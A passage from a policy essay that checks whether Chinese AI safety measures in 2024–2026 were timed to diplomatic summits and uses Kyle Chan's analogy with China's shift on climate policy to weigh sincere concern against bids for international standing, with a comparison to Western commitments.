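The explanation based on standing makes a prediction that anyone can check, because summits have dates.

| Safety measure | Next summit or conference | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 Commitments | Paris, seven weeks later | Standing |
| CnAISDA's launch, February 2025 | Launched at the Paris summit | Standing |
| TC260's AI safety working group, 20 March 2026 | Trump in Beijing, eight weeks later | Concern or party control |
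| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | Xi in Washington, nearly six weeks later | Concern or commerce |
| Governance framework 3.0, September 2026 | Xi in Washington, about a week later | Concern or party control |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24 October 2026 | Shenzhen, less than four weeks later | Concern |
| Tencent's Hy4, 4 November 2026 | Shenzhen, two weeks later | Concern or commerce |
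| Concordia AI's assessment for DeepSeek, 25 November 2026 | Miami, about three weeks later | Concern |
| DeepSeek's risk policy, 3 December 2026 | Miami, about two weeks later | Unclear until DeepSeek applies it |

The timing of version 3.0 looks suspicious until one remembers that TC260 publishes a new version every September.

The timing of the company measures looks more like a pattern, but it could be chance. Four of the five in the table came within four weeks before a summit. However, China and the United States had so many meetings between Trump's visit to Beijing in May and the Miami summit in December, with the World AI Conference in between, that about half of all days fell within four weeks before one. If the companies had chosen their dates at random, at least four of the five would have fallen in those periods about one time in five. The two DeepSeek dates were probably connected,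 which would leave fewer than five independent cases.

Model releases also affect when companies announce safety measures. Moonshot and Tencent announced theirs along with new models, and a company usually launches a model when it is ready or when a competitor is about to launch one. Timing was useful evidence against CnAISDA in early 2025, when summits were rare. For the company decisions of late 2026, how much a measure burdens the company is more informative than when it was announced.

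### China's change of mind on climate

Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher who has written about Chinese open models, argues in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) that China's change of attitude on climate policy shows how the country might come to take large-scale AI risks more seriously.

China joined the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a founding member in 1988, but for years it resisted binding commitments that might slow its growth. Some Chinese commentators described climate policy as a Western plot to hold the country back. Guo responded to American warnings about AI in much the same way in September 2026. In 2007 President Hu Jintao called development the "first priority" (第一要务) for developing countries, and in 2026 TC260 used the same phrase for AI innovation. The phrase is common in party language, so its reuse is weak evidence of a connection, but the priorities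 are similar.

According to Chan, the change came when Chinese leaders saw climate change as a threat to China itself. Twelve government agencies spent four years on a national assessment, published in 2006, which found that droughts and other effects were already endangering ecosystems and food supplies. In 2011 clean technology became central to the five-year plan, and public climate denial largely disappeared. Chan concludes that foreigners should present AI safety as a Chinese interest instead of a foreign demand. He� also concludes that officials don't need to believe in imminent superintelligence to act on cyberattacks or biological risks.

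The climate comparison supports patience with China's early reluctance, but it has two weaknesses. China could cut emissions by building solar panels and electric cars, which became enormous export industries, but AI safety offers no comparable business so far. China also took about two decades after the panel's founding to change its position on climate, and AI is developing on a much shorter timescale.

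China has not yet produced an equivalent of the 2006 assessment for AI either. The governance framework lists risks but doesn't estimate how much damage they could do to China. Chen Yixin's fear that attackers could use American models against Chinese infrastructure may be the start of such a change, since he is describing an advanced model as a domestic danger.

### Mixed motives in both countries

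Chan's account also helps answer whether a wish for standing rules out real concern. China had a selfish reason to build clean energy, because it imports so much oil and gas. Chan argues that this can't be the whole explanation, since China has plenty of its own coal and is still trying to use less of it. The example isn't perfect, as China has also kept building coal power stations, but it is sound to look for cases where two motives that usually lead to the same action would lead to different ones.

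Moonshot's removal of security data is such a case for AI companies. Chinese open models gain prestige by matching the best American ones, and Moonshot gave up some ability in a field where comparisons attract a lot of attention. The Chinese state has not yet faced as clear a choice in public. It would if CAC blocked the release of a leading Chinese model over a biological risk when that model would have embarrassed American competitors. Until something like that happens, the diplomatic record is compatible with both sincere and cynical officials, and the government probably contains some of each.

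The same doubts apply to Western promises. Amodei combined a warning about catastrophe with a plan to preserve the lead of democracies, including the one where his company is based. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world", which is as open a bid for influence as anything in China's Action Plan. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Most of the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments did so at a summit covered by the world's press, and several have since weakened their promises to pause.

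Dismissing every promise made from mixed motives would mean dismissing nearly all of these. The leading Western developers differ from most Chinese ones in having published more evidence that outsiders can check.

The comparison between governments is less favourable to the West. Neither Washington nor Beijing had accepted any limit on frontier development by early December 2026, and the Trump administration opposed global rules in principle. Beijing supports such rules but wants to make them through the United Nations. Remler points out that China can build coalitions with developing countries there, and a binding agreement on frontier models among so many countries would probably take years.
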